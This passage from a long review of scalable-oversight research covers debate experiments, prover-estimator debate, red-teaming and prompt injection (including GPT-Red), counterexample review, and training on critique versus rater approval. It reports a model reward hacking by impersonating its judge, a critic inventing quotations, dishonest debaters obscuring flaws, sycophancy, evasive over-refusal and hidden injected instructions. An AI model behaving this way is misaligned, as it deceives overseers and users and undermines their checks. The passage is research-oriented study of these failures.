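|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The researchers also made the arguments more persuasive by generating up to 16 and keeping the one that another model rated most likely to convince the judge. This made the judge more accurate with debaters but less accurate with consultants, since nobody contradicted a consultant arguing for the wrong answer.

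The design favoured debate in two ways. First, consultants had to defend the wrong answer half the time, a harsher test than most advice would face. Second, the judge couldn't read the story, so the debaters were supplying evidence as well as criticism. A model judge that read the story scored 92.5%, so much of debate's benefit could have come from passing on the right quotations.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) tested debate on other tasks where the debaters had no text hidden from the judge. When the judge was somewhat weaker than the debaters, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. When a model could choose which answer to defend, judges were less likely to reinforce a wrong choice after a debate than after a consultancy. Debate may therefore still be the safer source of rewards, even where it adds little accuracy.

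### Labelling a stronger model's answers

A judge's verdict can serve as a reward label, which marks an answer as right or wrong in training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests whether debate makes these labels more accurate when the judge can see the whole problem. The author model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle from ARC-AGI-2. In the debate, a critic, which was the same model with different instructions, agreed or disagreed with the solution. In the consultancy, the author model argued for its solution without a critic. Neither role required the model to defend an answer against its own assessment.

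The table shows the change in the judge's macro-averaged F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms, from consultancy to debate. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem itself instead of relying on what the others said.

| Author model and critic | Judge | Task | Change in F1 (points) | Judge checked: consultancy / debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
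| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% / 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% / 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% / 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% / 53% |

The gains in the first three rows are statistically significant, though the one for Qwen3.5-122B fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. These gains came mainly from a drop of 7 to 10 points in the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted. The share of right answers that it rejected hardly changed. Accepting fewer wrong answers is valuable in training, because each one accepted rewards the author model for a mistake.

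Elasky and colleagues argue that debate helps when two conditions hold. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when the judge sees only the answer, and the judge must check the critic's claims. Where both conditions held, the judge scored within 3 points of the critic, so debate should have beaten judging the answer alone by roughly as much as the critic did. In the last two rows, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges checked less once they had a critic's opinion to summarise.

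Since both conditions failed in the same two pairings, the experiment can't show which of them matters more. Five pairings are also too few to establish a general rule. For a developer, the most useful result may be that one independent critique was enough, without rebuttals. Judges reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time whether they read the whole debate or just the opening statements.

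### Judges who already hold a belief

Most people who judge a debate already have an opinion about the subject. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) measured how debate changes these opinions. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements on ten topics in science and technology, including supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair.

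The researchers recruited 507 people and asked each which statement was true before showing them a debate or consultancy. They arranged for about half of each group to start with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. This let them count people who abandoned a true belief as well as those who corrected a false one. Each person saw only one debate or consultancy, so earlier ones couldn't influence the answer.

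Among people who judged the same statements before and after a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, although people became more confident. The rise after debate is statistically significant, but the percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, and for a group that size 57.6% is within the margin of error of guessing. The group's starting accuracy was also unusually low, so it might have risen somewhat if people had answered twice without a debate. Two more groups read debates before discussing them with others, and their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 percentage points. Pooling all three groups gives a rise from about 48% to 59%, which is probably a better estimate.

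The results for AI judges were more mixed than the paper's title suggests. The researchers tested the judges both with their own beliefs and with instructions to hold a true or false belief about the topic.

| Judge | Own beliefs: before / after debate | Assigned beliefs: before / after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% / 90.4% | 51.5% / 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% / 96.0% | 52.5% / 53.8% |
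| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% / 91.3% | 50.3% / 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% / 84.8% | 53.8% / 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% / 78.9% | 52.3% / 50.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% / 47.5% | – |

Only four of these changes are statistically significant: GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss with their own beliefs, and the gains by Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o with assigned ones. Most of the models could already give the right answers, so they had little to learn from the debate. When using their own beliefs, all the models except Gemma were still more accurate than the human judges after the debate.

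The assigned beliefs are an imperfect substitute for human error. Each model had instructions to answer from a given point of view but also to revise it for strong reasons, so a model that kept a false belief may just have been following the first instruction. The comparison therefore doesn't show that people are better judges than models. But debate made the smallest model in the table a much worse judge, which suggests that developers should test a model as a judge before relying on it.

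The study covered only ten topics, and no outside expert checked the statements. The evidence that people applied what they had learned to related claims is also weak. A separate group read a debate about one statement and then judged another on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from chance.

### Letting the debaters concede

A debater that discovers it is wrong has to keep arguing or lose. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes the incentive to keep arguing. Two models that disagree look for the crux, the premise or step they disagree on, and examine the evidence for it. After each turn, either model can keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and the judge then reads the discussion and answers.

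The models no longer gain by hiding a weak point, but they are also no longer rewarded for finding one in the other's argument. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are honest, and the method depends on this. They tested the method only with prompts, so the results show how models respond to instructions to cooperate, not what they would learn if they were rewarded for cooperating.

The tests used hard multiple-choice questions that exactly one of the two models initially answered correctly. The table gives averages over three sets of questions and two weak judges, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B.

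| How the answer was chosen | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% |
| Judge after debate | 52.2% | 46.3% |
| Judge after separate advice from both models | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| Judge after disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% |
| Always taking the stronger model's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% |

Overall, disagreement resolution scored 62.1% and debate 49.2%. Choosing between the two answers at random would have scored 50%, so these debates gave weak judges almost no help. For GPT-4o and Claude, even disagreement resolution did worse than taking Claude's answer.

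The judge contributed little. When the two models agreed, GPT-4o mini accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases, including when that answer was wrong. In practice, this is closer to peer debate than to supervision. It may suit a weak judge and two models with a good record of honesty, but it offers no protection if both models try to mislead the judge. With stronger judges, debate did slightly better than disagreement resolution.

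### Flaws that nobody can find

Bob won the argument about prime numbers because he could tell which half of each range Alice had miscounted. A dishonest debater can prevent this by splitting a false claim into parts so that nobody can locate the error. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She and her opponent, Bob, can use a quick test to find out that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them could be infeasible for any computer. Alice divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he doesn't know which. If he picks a range without a factor, he loses. Barnes described this problem in 2020 after it arose in experiments with debate.

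One solution is to make Alice write out her whole argument in enough detail for a person to check, but that gives up the main advantage of a short debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, instead change what Bob has to do. In their protocol:

1. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true.
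3. Alice chooses one of them and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process for that claim until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

Alice can't earn much from a flaw that neither debater can find, because her reward depends on how large Bob's errors are and whether she identifies their direction. Suppose her argument needs ten claims to be true, and both debaters know that one is false but not which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true and adds that one of them must be false, so he still rejects the conclusion. Whichever claim Alice chooses is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw among ten smaller claims in the next round, his error there is at most 0.01.

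Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob has a strategy that limits a dishonest Alice's average reward and needs computation comparable to hers. To show that an honest Alice wins, they make two further assumptions. She must be able to answer all the smaller claims correctly, and her argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the smaller claims don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each smaller claim has probability at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ measures how fragile the argument is.

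In one of the researchers' examples, two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, which gives a ρ of 4. An argument with ten indispensable steps has a ρ of 10, because a 1% chance of error in each step can add up to a 10% chance that the conclusion fails. The protocol therefore works poorly for long mathematical proofs, which the researchers suggest checking by computer instead. It also rejects a true claim if Alice has only a fragile argument for it, so some correct answers are lost. The guarantee against dishonest arguments doesn't depend on stability.

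The proof concerns average rewards, so individual verdicts can still be wrong, and it assumes the final human judgement is correct. The bound on Bob's computation grows so fast with the number of smaller claims that having ten at a time would multiply it by more than a billion. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but the procedure that constructs it needs the correct answers, so training would have to find the strategy some other way. A 2026 revision corrects an error in how an earlier version of the main theorem defined stability. Nobody yet knows how well language models would learn to play this game.

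### What the verdict teaches the author model

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained models on a judge's verdicts, while the experiments with Elasky's and Carro's judges only measured verdicts. Their author model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a critic with the same parameters argued that each solution was wrong. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite then judged the final answer eight times. If it accepted the answer six of the eight times, the author model earned a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

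Without a critic, the author model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes (reward hacking), so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. With a critic, these exploits didn't become common, and accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward was based on the answer key.

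The gain in peak accuracy is small, but maintaining that accuracy matters more because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. Some of the improvement in stability might come from slower learning, because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate and used only about half of each batch to train the author model.

Training on the judge's verdict rewarded the critic for winning, whether or not its advice was good. Late in training, it rarely confirmed correct solutions, even when instructed to. It found real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled about the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the author model of misreading the question. Letting the author model reply to the critique made the weakened judge more reliable, so rebuttals may be useful in training even though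 they made no difference to Elasky's labels.

Without a limit on length, the critic won almost every debate by writing long critiques. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the critic was rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth, as determined by the answer key, it could learn to recognise correct solutions but made slow progress in persuading the judge.

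The verdict doesn't tell the author model which step was wrong, and the model doesn't learn to use a critique because it never revises its solution. The judge marks only the final answer, so a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning can earn full reward. The model is also rewarded for errors that both the critic and the judge miss. A developer who wants the author model to correct its work must therefore also give it the critique and let it revise. The developer should also check that a critic trained to win arguments doesn't persuade the model to abandon correct answers.

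## Red-teaming as a source of critique

The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained could win by quibbling about wording, because the judge saw only arguments. By contrast, a red team, which can consist of people or models, succeeds only if it finds an input on which a model's output fails. Anyone can then rerun that input to confirm the failure and, later, to check whether a repair has removed it.

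### From a failure to a tested repair

A reviewer of a program that prices the pens in the earlier example might comment that it "may mishandle small orders", which could be true or invented. A red team would report that the program charges £24 for ten pens when it should charge £30, because the discount applies only to orders of more than ten.

Someone then has to reread the offer to confirm the failure, since the expected price could be wrong instead of the program. After that, the developer can correct the one receipt, or fix every such order by changing the program's condition from "ten or more" to "more than ten". With a language model, one can likewise revise a single answer or change the model itself, usually by training it on the failures.

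Rerunning the ten-pen order isn't enough to test the repair, because a special rule for ten pens would also pass. An order for ten notebooks would expose that rule, and twelve pens should still cost £28.80. A model trained on its failures can also memorise them, or start refusing anything that resembles them, so developers need to test it on new attacks and on harmless requests. They also need to repeat each test, because a model's outputs vary. A model that fails on an input 10% of the time will still pass 20 runs in a row about 12% of the time.

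According to OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6, when someone reports a jailbreak (an input that gets the model to break its safety rules), the company reproduces it, adds a defence and tests again.

### Early searches by models and by people

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) automated the search for chatbot failures. One model wrote questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier flagged offensive answers. Given only a short prompt asking for a list of questions, the first model wrote 500,000. The chatbot answered 3.7% of them offensively, which gave the researchers 18,444 failures to study. These failures suggested fixes such as removing particular examples from the training data.

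Reinforcement learning made the attacker much more successful, and its questions drew offensive answers over 40% of the time. However, 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because the attacker had found one weakness and kept exploiting it. Developers learn little from seeing the same failure repeatedly. The classifier also missed some offensive answers and flagged some harmless ones, so Perez and colleagues recommend having people or other classifiers check what it flags.

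For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attempts to get a model to say something harmful. At each turn, the attacker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. The researchers used these choices to train a model that scored how harmless a reply was, then used the scores to build safer chatbots. One kind generated 16 replies and kept the least harmful, and another was trained on the scores through reinforcement learning.

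The chatbots trained with reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, while the other kinds showed no such trend. The chatbots that chose among 16 replies were the hardest to attack at every size, but they tended to avoid harm by being evasive. Ganguli and colleagues also tested chatbots whose only protection was a prompt with examples of good behaviour. Such prompts had worked well on fixed tests, but these chatbots were about as easy to attack as those without the examples. Fixed tests can therefore overstate a model's safety against people who adapt to it.

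Even this large search was narrower than its size suggests, since about 50 people made roughly 80% of the attempts.

### Training the attacker and the defender together

When developers train a model on a fixed set of attacks, it may learn to resist little beyond those attacks. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) kept the attacks changing by having one model play both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a request to make its purpose harder to recognise, and the defender answers it without seeing the attacker's reasoning. Another model then judges whether the request and the answer were harmful and whether the answer was a refusal.

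Half of the original requests are harmless, and the attacker tries to make those look suspicious. The attacker wins if the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request, so the defender can't succeed by refusing everything. The attacker also earns a reward for not changing whether a request is harmful.

Liu and colleagues prove that if training reached a point where neither the attacker nor the defender could do better by changing its strategy, every answer would count as safe. In their simplified game, a refusal scores zero. If any request still led to a negative score, the attacker would use it, and the defender would then do better by refusing. But "safe" means safe according to the judging model, and nothing guarantees that training reaches this point.

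Five models were trained on 26,000 requests. The table covers disguised requests from WildJailbreak, a collection of attacks and harmless lookalikes. It also covers plainly worded requests from XSTest that are harmless but meant to sound dangerous.

| Model | Harmful answers to disguised requests: before / after | Disguised harmless requests answered | Plain harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
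| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6% / 53.9% | 99.2% / 96.6% | 87.2% / 89.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% / 48.9% | 99.2% / 97.9% | 94.8% / 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2% / 37.2% | 99.2% / 96.9% | 95.6% / 96.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% / 21.4% | 98.4% / 93.6% | 92.4% / 94.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safety training removed | 99.1% / 24.0% | 99.2% / 80.6% | 98.8% / 92.0% |

Harmful answers fell sharply, but the models also refused more of the disguised harmless requests. The ordinary Llama model left 6.4% of them unanswered, up from 1.6%. That increase is modest compared with the effect of one rival method, which cut the share of plain harmless requests that Llama answered from 92.4% to 0.4%. The rival method would have seemed nearly perfect to a developer who measured only harmful answers.

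Training against a changing attacker did help. Qwen2.5-14B gave harmful answers to 37.2% of the disguised requests after this training, compared with 50.5% after training on fixed attacks. But it also answered slightly fewer of the disguised harmless requests, 96.9% compared with 98.8%.

Training both the attacker and the defender also kept the attacks varied. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. When the defender was trained too, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. But a separate system that planned attacks over several turns still succeeded against the three trained Qwen models 62% to 80% of the time, down from 76% to 88% before training.

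### GPT-Red and instructions hidden in documents

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea at OpenAI on a much larger scale. It mainly studied prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in a web page, email or file that an agent will read. In each exercise, the attacking model, also called GPT-Red, can usually change only one such item. It tries an attack on the defender and revises it based on the result before submitting a final version. Automatic checks give it no reward for attacks that break the rules of the exercise, such as altering something a real attacker couldn't reach. The defender earns its reward by resisting the attack and completing the user's task.

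In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so the researchers trained GPT-Red against many defenders with different weaknesses. They then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a post about the same work, reports that the attacker succeeded against the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Part of this lead probably comes from being able to test and revise attacks, since GPT-5.5, as an attacker, roughly matched the human red-teamers with a single attempt but did much better when it could try attacks on the defender first. GPT-Red also achieved all three of its goals against a real vending-machine agent after practising on a simulation, so its findings also applied outside artificial exercises.

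To test GPT-5.6 on fresh cases, Wallace and colleagues held back the stronger half of one set of attacks, several whole datasets and all the tasks in which an agent writes software. The model resisted from just over 50% to 89% of the attacks across these tests. In another test, GPT-Red wrote new attacks against it and succeeded less than 4% of the time. But GPT-Red finished training before GPT-5.6 learned from its attacks, so an attacker trained against GPT-5.6 would be a harder test.

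Some of the largest improvements were in resisting text that imitates the model's own reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. Chen and colleagues found a similar weakness in a model that rejected false claims from outside sources but accepted them when they appeared in its own reasoning.

OpenAI says that GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities didn't suffer and that the gains didn't come from refusing legitimate requests. The claim is plausible because training rewarded the defender for finishing the task, but OpenAI's post gives no refusal rates, so readers can't compare any drawback with the one Liu and colleagues measured.

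### Looking for counterexamples

A reviewer can also search for failures in reasoning. Suppose a proof claims that *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every whole number *n*, starting from zero. A reviewer who finds the proof unconvincing has offered an opinion, but one who points out that *n* = 40 gives 1,681, or 41 × 41, has refuted the claim. For a program, the equivalent of this counterexample is a failing test.

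The reviewer can propose a rival explanation for an experimental result and a way to test it. The explanation remains speculative until someone runs the test. Huang and colleagues suggested that some of Self-Refine's gains came from an unclear first prompt, then tested this by trying a clearer one.

*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes tools for research in economic theory, pairs the model that proposes a result with another that tries to refute it. The documentation rates searching for counterexamples above checking an existing proof. If the second model finds no counterexample, a person must confirm that it hasn't missed one.

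A proposed counterexample also needs checking. The review instructions in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tell a model to distrust the supplied derivation, check that the case meets every condition of the claim and recompute the important quantities. The model then labels the counterexample verified, invalid or inconclusive. A counterexample can be valid even if its derivation is flawed. For example, someone who factors 1,681 incorrectly may still be right that it isn't prime.

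A program can check a counterexample written in a formal language. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) reports that training a model to write such counterexamples let it solve 95 more of 1,058 textbook problems on its first attempt than the strongest competing model. In *KAPPA* (2026), a system for checking proofs in statistics papers, a separate model decides whether suspected faults are real and supplies counterexamples. No model in the system reviews its own work.

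### Reviewers in a research system

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system in which models search the literature, write programs and attempt proofs for a mathematician. A model can't mark a program as finished until the program passes its tests and a reviewer accepts both the code and the tests' expected results. The review makes it harder for a model to pass by writing easy or incorrect tests. Several reviewers must also approve each written report, and the system warns the user if it can't satisfy them.

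The mathematician Marc Lackenby used the system on an open problem about finite groups. A group can be described by a list of equations, and the question was whether every finite group has a description in which removing any one equation would make the group infinite. One set of models tried to prove this and another tried to disprove it.

The search for a disproof found two descriptions without the property. The model in charge recognised that these weren't counterexamples, since the same groups might have other descriptions with the property. A reviewer then noticed a way to prove that the answer was yes. A reviewer also found a gap in the resulting proof and described precisely what was missing. It took an expert, Lackenby, to fill the gap, and he saw how when he read the objection.

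The system solved 23 of 48 research-level problems on FrontierMath Tier 4 (48%), a record at the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it was built on, had scored 19%. Zheng and colleagues credit the enforced reviews along with the parallel lines of work and the tools, but they didn't measure the effect of review separately. The system also had no limit on computation, while the standard test limits how much text a model can generate. It is therefore unclear how many of the extra solutions came from the reviewers.

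Review sometimes did harm. When a model couldn't repair a flawed argument, repeated revision occasionally left it still wrong, but with errors the reviewers could no longer detect, which Zheng and colleagues call "reviewer-pleasing bias". In other cases, the models never agreed and their reasoning got worse with each round. A counterexample offers some protection against undetected errors, because rewording a claim can't make 1,681 prime, but only if someone keeps the counterexample and tests the revised claim against it.

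### What a search can't establish

Failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that none exists. The formula *n*² + *n* + 41 gives a prime for every integer *n* from 0 to 39, but at *n* = 40 it gives 1681, which is 41².

Random testing can at least put a limit on how common failures are. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests, its failure rate on inputs of that kind is probably below 0.1%, since a rate that high would produce at least one failure about 95% of the time. But at a rate just below that limit, a service that handles a million such inputs a day could fail almost 1,000 times a day. The limit doesn't apply to other kinds of input, or to failures the classifier can't recognise. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find whole classes of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider. GPT-Red has also had less training on images and long conversations.

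Resistance to attack also doesn't show that a model has learned to seek criticism. In these experiments, the model is attacked whether or not it seeks criticism, and it gets no reward for asking. Testing whether it has learned to do so would require tasks in which it can request a review, sometimes needs one, and has to decide when to ask.

Training a model to ignore planted instructions could make it less willing to use good advice, since sound critique may reach it through the same documents and tools. Ma and colleagues found a similar side effect when they trained models to resist pressure from users. Developers should therefore include some documents with true corrections in the fresh tests, and check that the model still acts on those corrections.

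## Learning from critique compared with training for approval

A failing input from a red team and an objection from a reviewer both identify a particular fault. Much of the training of today's assistants uses a less informative signal, a rating of how much someone liked an output. Training on ratings can make a model less likely to do anything that lowers them, which may include asking a critic to look for faults.

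### One bill, two signals

Suppose the author model writes three replies to the customer who wants twelve pens, and a rater gives each a mark out of five.

| Reply | Total | Rating | Difference from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare figure | £28.80 (right) | 3 | 0 |
| A friendly explanation with a slip in the subtraction | £29.80 (wrong) | 4 | +1 |
| A friendly explanation that misreads the offer | £34.80 (wrong) | 2 | −1 |

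Reinforcement learning that compares each reply's rating with the average makes the second reply more likely, even though its total is wrong. The ratings contain some information, since training on them discourages the worst misreading. But a rating of 4 doesn't show that the rater liked the tone and missed the subtraction error.

A critic of the second reply might write "36 minus 7.20 is 28.80, not 29.80". This identifies which step is wrong and why, and the model can check it. However, a developer still has to turn the sentence into a reward or another signal that can change the model's parameters.

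### Imitating the revised answer

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, did this by training a model to imitate its own corrected work. They used summaries of Reddit posts, and their method, imitation learning from language feedback, has three steps:

1. A model drafts a summary, a person describes its most important shortcoming, and the model writes five revisions with that feedback in view.
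2. A model picks the revision that best incorporates the feedback.
3. The developer trains a model to write the chosen revision from the post alone.

The training examples in the third step leave out both the draft and the feedback, so the model learns to write a better first summary. It doesn't learn to ask for feedback or use it.

After training on 5,000 drafts revised using feedback, GPT-3 wrote summaries that people preferred to human-written ones 31.3% of the time. The figure was 22.5% for an earlier instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, which had written the drafts. Training on the unrevised drafts raised it to 27.3%, so the feedback accounts for at most about half of the gain. Training on human-written summaries gave 28.9%, too close to 31.3% to call the difference reliable.

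The revisions show a similar pattern. People preferred a revision to the original draft 59.4% of the time when the model revised without feedback, 63.9% when it revised with feedback, and 69.1% when a model also picked the best of the five revisions. Even the picked revisions incorporated the most important point of the feedback only 57.4% of the time.

People's choices between pairs of summaries were at least as effective as their written feedback in this experiment. The researchers trained a second model on these choices and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries from the instruction-tuned model. This beat every model trained on revisions alone, but required generating 64 summaries for each post. Combining the two methods did best, with a win rate of 50.8% against human summaries, which suggests that the choices and the written feedback provided different information.

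Human preference was also the measure of success, though, which favours a method trained on it. In one small result under that measure, picking the longest of the five revisions beat a random pick 65% of the time, while picking the one that best incorporated the feedback did so 56% of the time. Longer summaries may have covered more of the post, or they may just have looked more thorough.

### RL from Text Feedback

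In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine written critiques with a reward. They assume a critic is available during training but not afterwards, so they want the model to get the answer right on its first attempt. Ordinary reinforcement learning over a whole conversation can improve the second attempt without improving the first much, so they propose two additions to it.

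In the variant called self-distillation, the author model answers a question, reads a critique and revises its answer. Training then makes the model more likely to give the successful revision as its first answer, when it sees the question without the critique.

Whether a model learns from critiques can depend on which average the algorithm subtracts when it scores revisions. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a puzzle and two are right, an average of 0.25. After reading critiques, it gets all eight right. If the algorithm compares each revision with the average revision, every difference is 1 − 1 = 0 and the model learns nothing, even though the critiques worked. Song and colleagues subtract the average of the first attempts instead, so each revision gets +0.75. A revision that was still wrong would get −0.25 and become less likely. Training the model only to imitate correct revisions,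 as in a common form of the 2023 method, did worse in their tests because the model then learned nothing from the wrong ones.

The other variant, feedback modelling, trains the model to predict the critic's comment on its answer. One reason this can improve the answers is that the critic describes what went wrong after every failure, while rewards can be very rare at the start of training. On one puzzle, the untrained model succeeded about once in 1,000 attempts, so it would almost always have received a reward of zero. The researchers support this explanation with a mathematical analysis, but it covers only a simplified model early in training.

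The author model was Llama 3.1 8B, and the critic was Qwen3-235B. The table gives results for first attempts, with no critic present.

| Test | Untrained | Reward only | Reward, with critiques between attempts | Matching the revision | Predicting the critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
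| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5% | 4.2% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| LitBench (stories, out of 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench (out of 10) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

*The mathematics results are for models trained on a problem set called DeepMath.*

On two of the three puzzles, letting the model read critiques during ordinary reinforcement learning did not improve its first attempts, while the two new methods more than doubled its accuracy. The gains in mathematics were much smaller. On AIME, the difference between 4.2% and 5.8% is about half a problem.

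The explanations in the critiques contributed to these gains. When the researchers replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, self-distillation did worse on both the logic puzzles and the mathematics. This is the most direct evidence here that models learn something from an explanation that they don't learn from a verdict alone.

The critic had about 30 times as many parameters as the model, so some of what the model learned may have been the critic's knowledge. A comment that gives away the solution would act much like a worked example. Song and colleagues also note that real feedback may be noisy or subjective, so developers would probably have to filter it.

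Feedback modelling, which trains a model to predict a critic's comments, also lets the model critique its own work. Song and colleagues let the trained model criticise and revise its answers for up to five rounds. It improved more than a model trained only with rewards, although the gains levelled off after a few rounds.

### Training on what raters prefer

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train for approval. People compare two replies to the same request and choose the one they prefer. Developers train a preference model to predict these choices by giving each reply a score *s*, usually with the formula

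P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*_A − *s*_B))

Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the assistant to produce high-scoring replies. This rewards whatever led raters to choose one reply over another, whether it was accuracy, length or agreement with the user.

Even a slight preference for agreeable replies can have a large effect. Suppose raters choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal replies 55 times in 100. The preference model then scores the agreeable reply about 0.20 higher, and a system that always returns the higher-scoring reply will agree with the user every time.

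Accuracy can outweigh agreement. If raters choose the accurate reply 60 times in 100, accuracy is worth about 0.41, and an accurate reply that contradicts the user will beat a wrong one that agrees. The danger is greatest where raters can't tell which reply is accurate, because they may then choose the one that agrees with the user.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) estimated how different features of a reply affect whether people prefer it. GPT-4 described 15,000 pairs of replies from a public set of human preferences using 23 features, such as truthfulness. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. But people also favoured truthful replies, and no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

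Researchers tested the preference model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It preferred a reply that endorsed the misconception to a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation to the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions it chose the endorsement 45% of the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers made the test deliberately severe by picking the most persuasive of 4,096 candidates for each endorsement.

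Optimising for the preference model had mixed effects. Using it to pick the best of up to 32 replies reduced two kinds of sycophancy, including repeating a user's mistakes. But during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat a user's mistakes and to give biased feedback on work the user liked or disliked. Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic when that training began, so RLHF can't have been the only cause.

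A larger analysis suggests the link is even weaker. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with claims that needed correcting. For three sets of human preferences, they measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one.

| Users' claims | HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | Chatbot Arena (users of a public website) | Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) |
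|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

*Figures are in percentage points.*

The researchers conclude that raters often reward agreement where it is appropriate. This conclusion fits two of the datasets better than it fits Chatbot Arena, whose users favoured agreement more strongly on invalid moral claims than on valid factual ones. The differences between datasets suggest that the preference for agreement depends on who is rating and what they are judging. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on these preferences, and a weak preference can still grow when training optimises for it.

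### When wrong answers become more convincing

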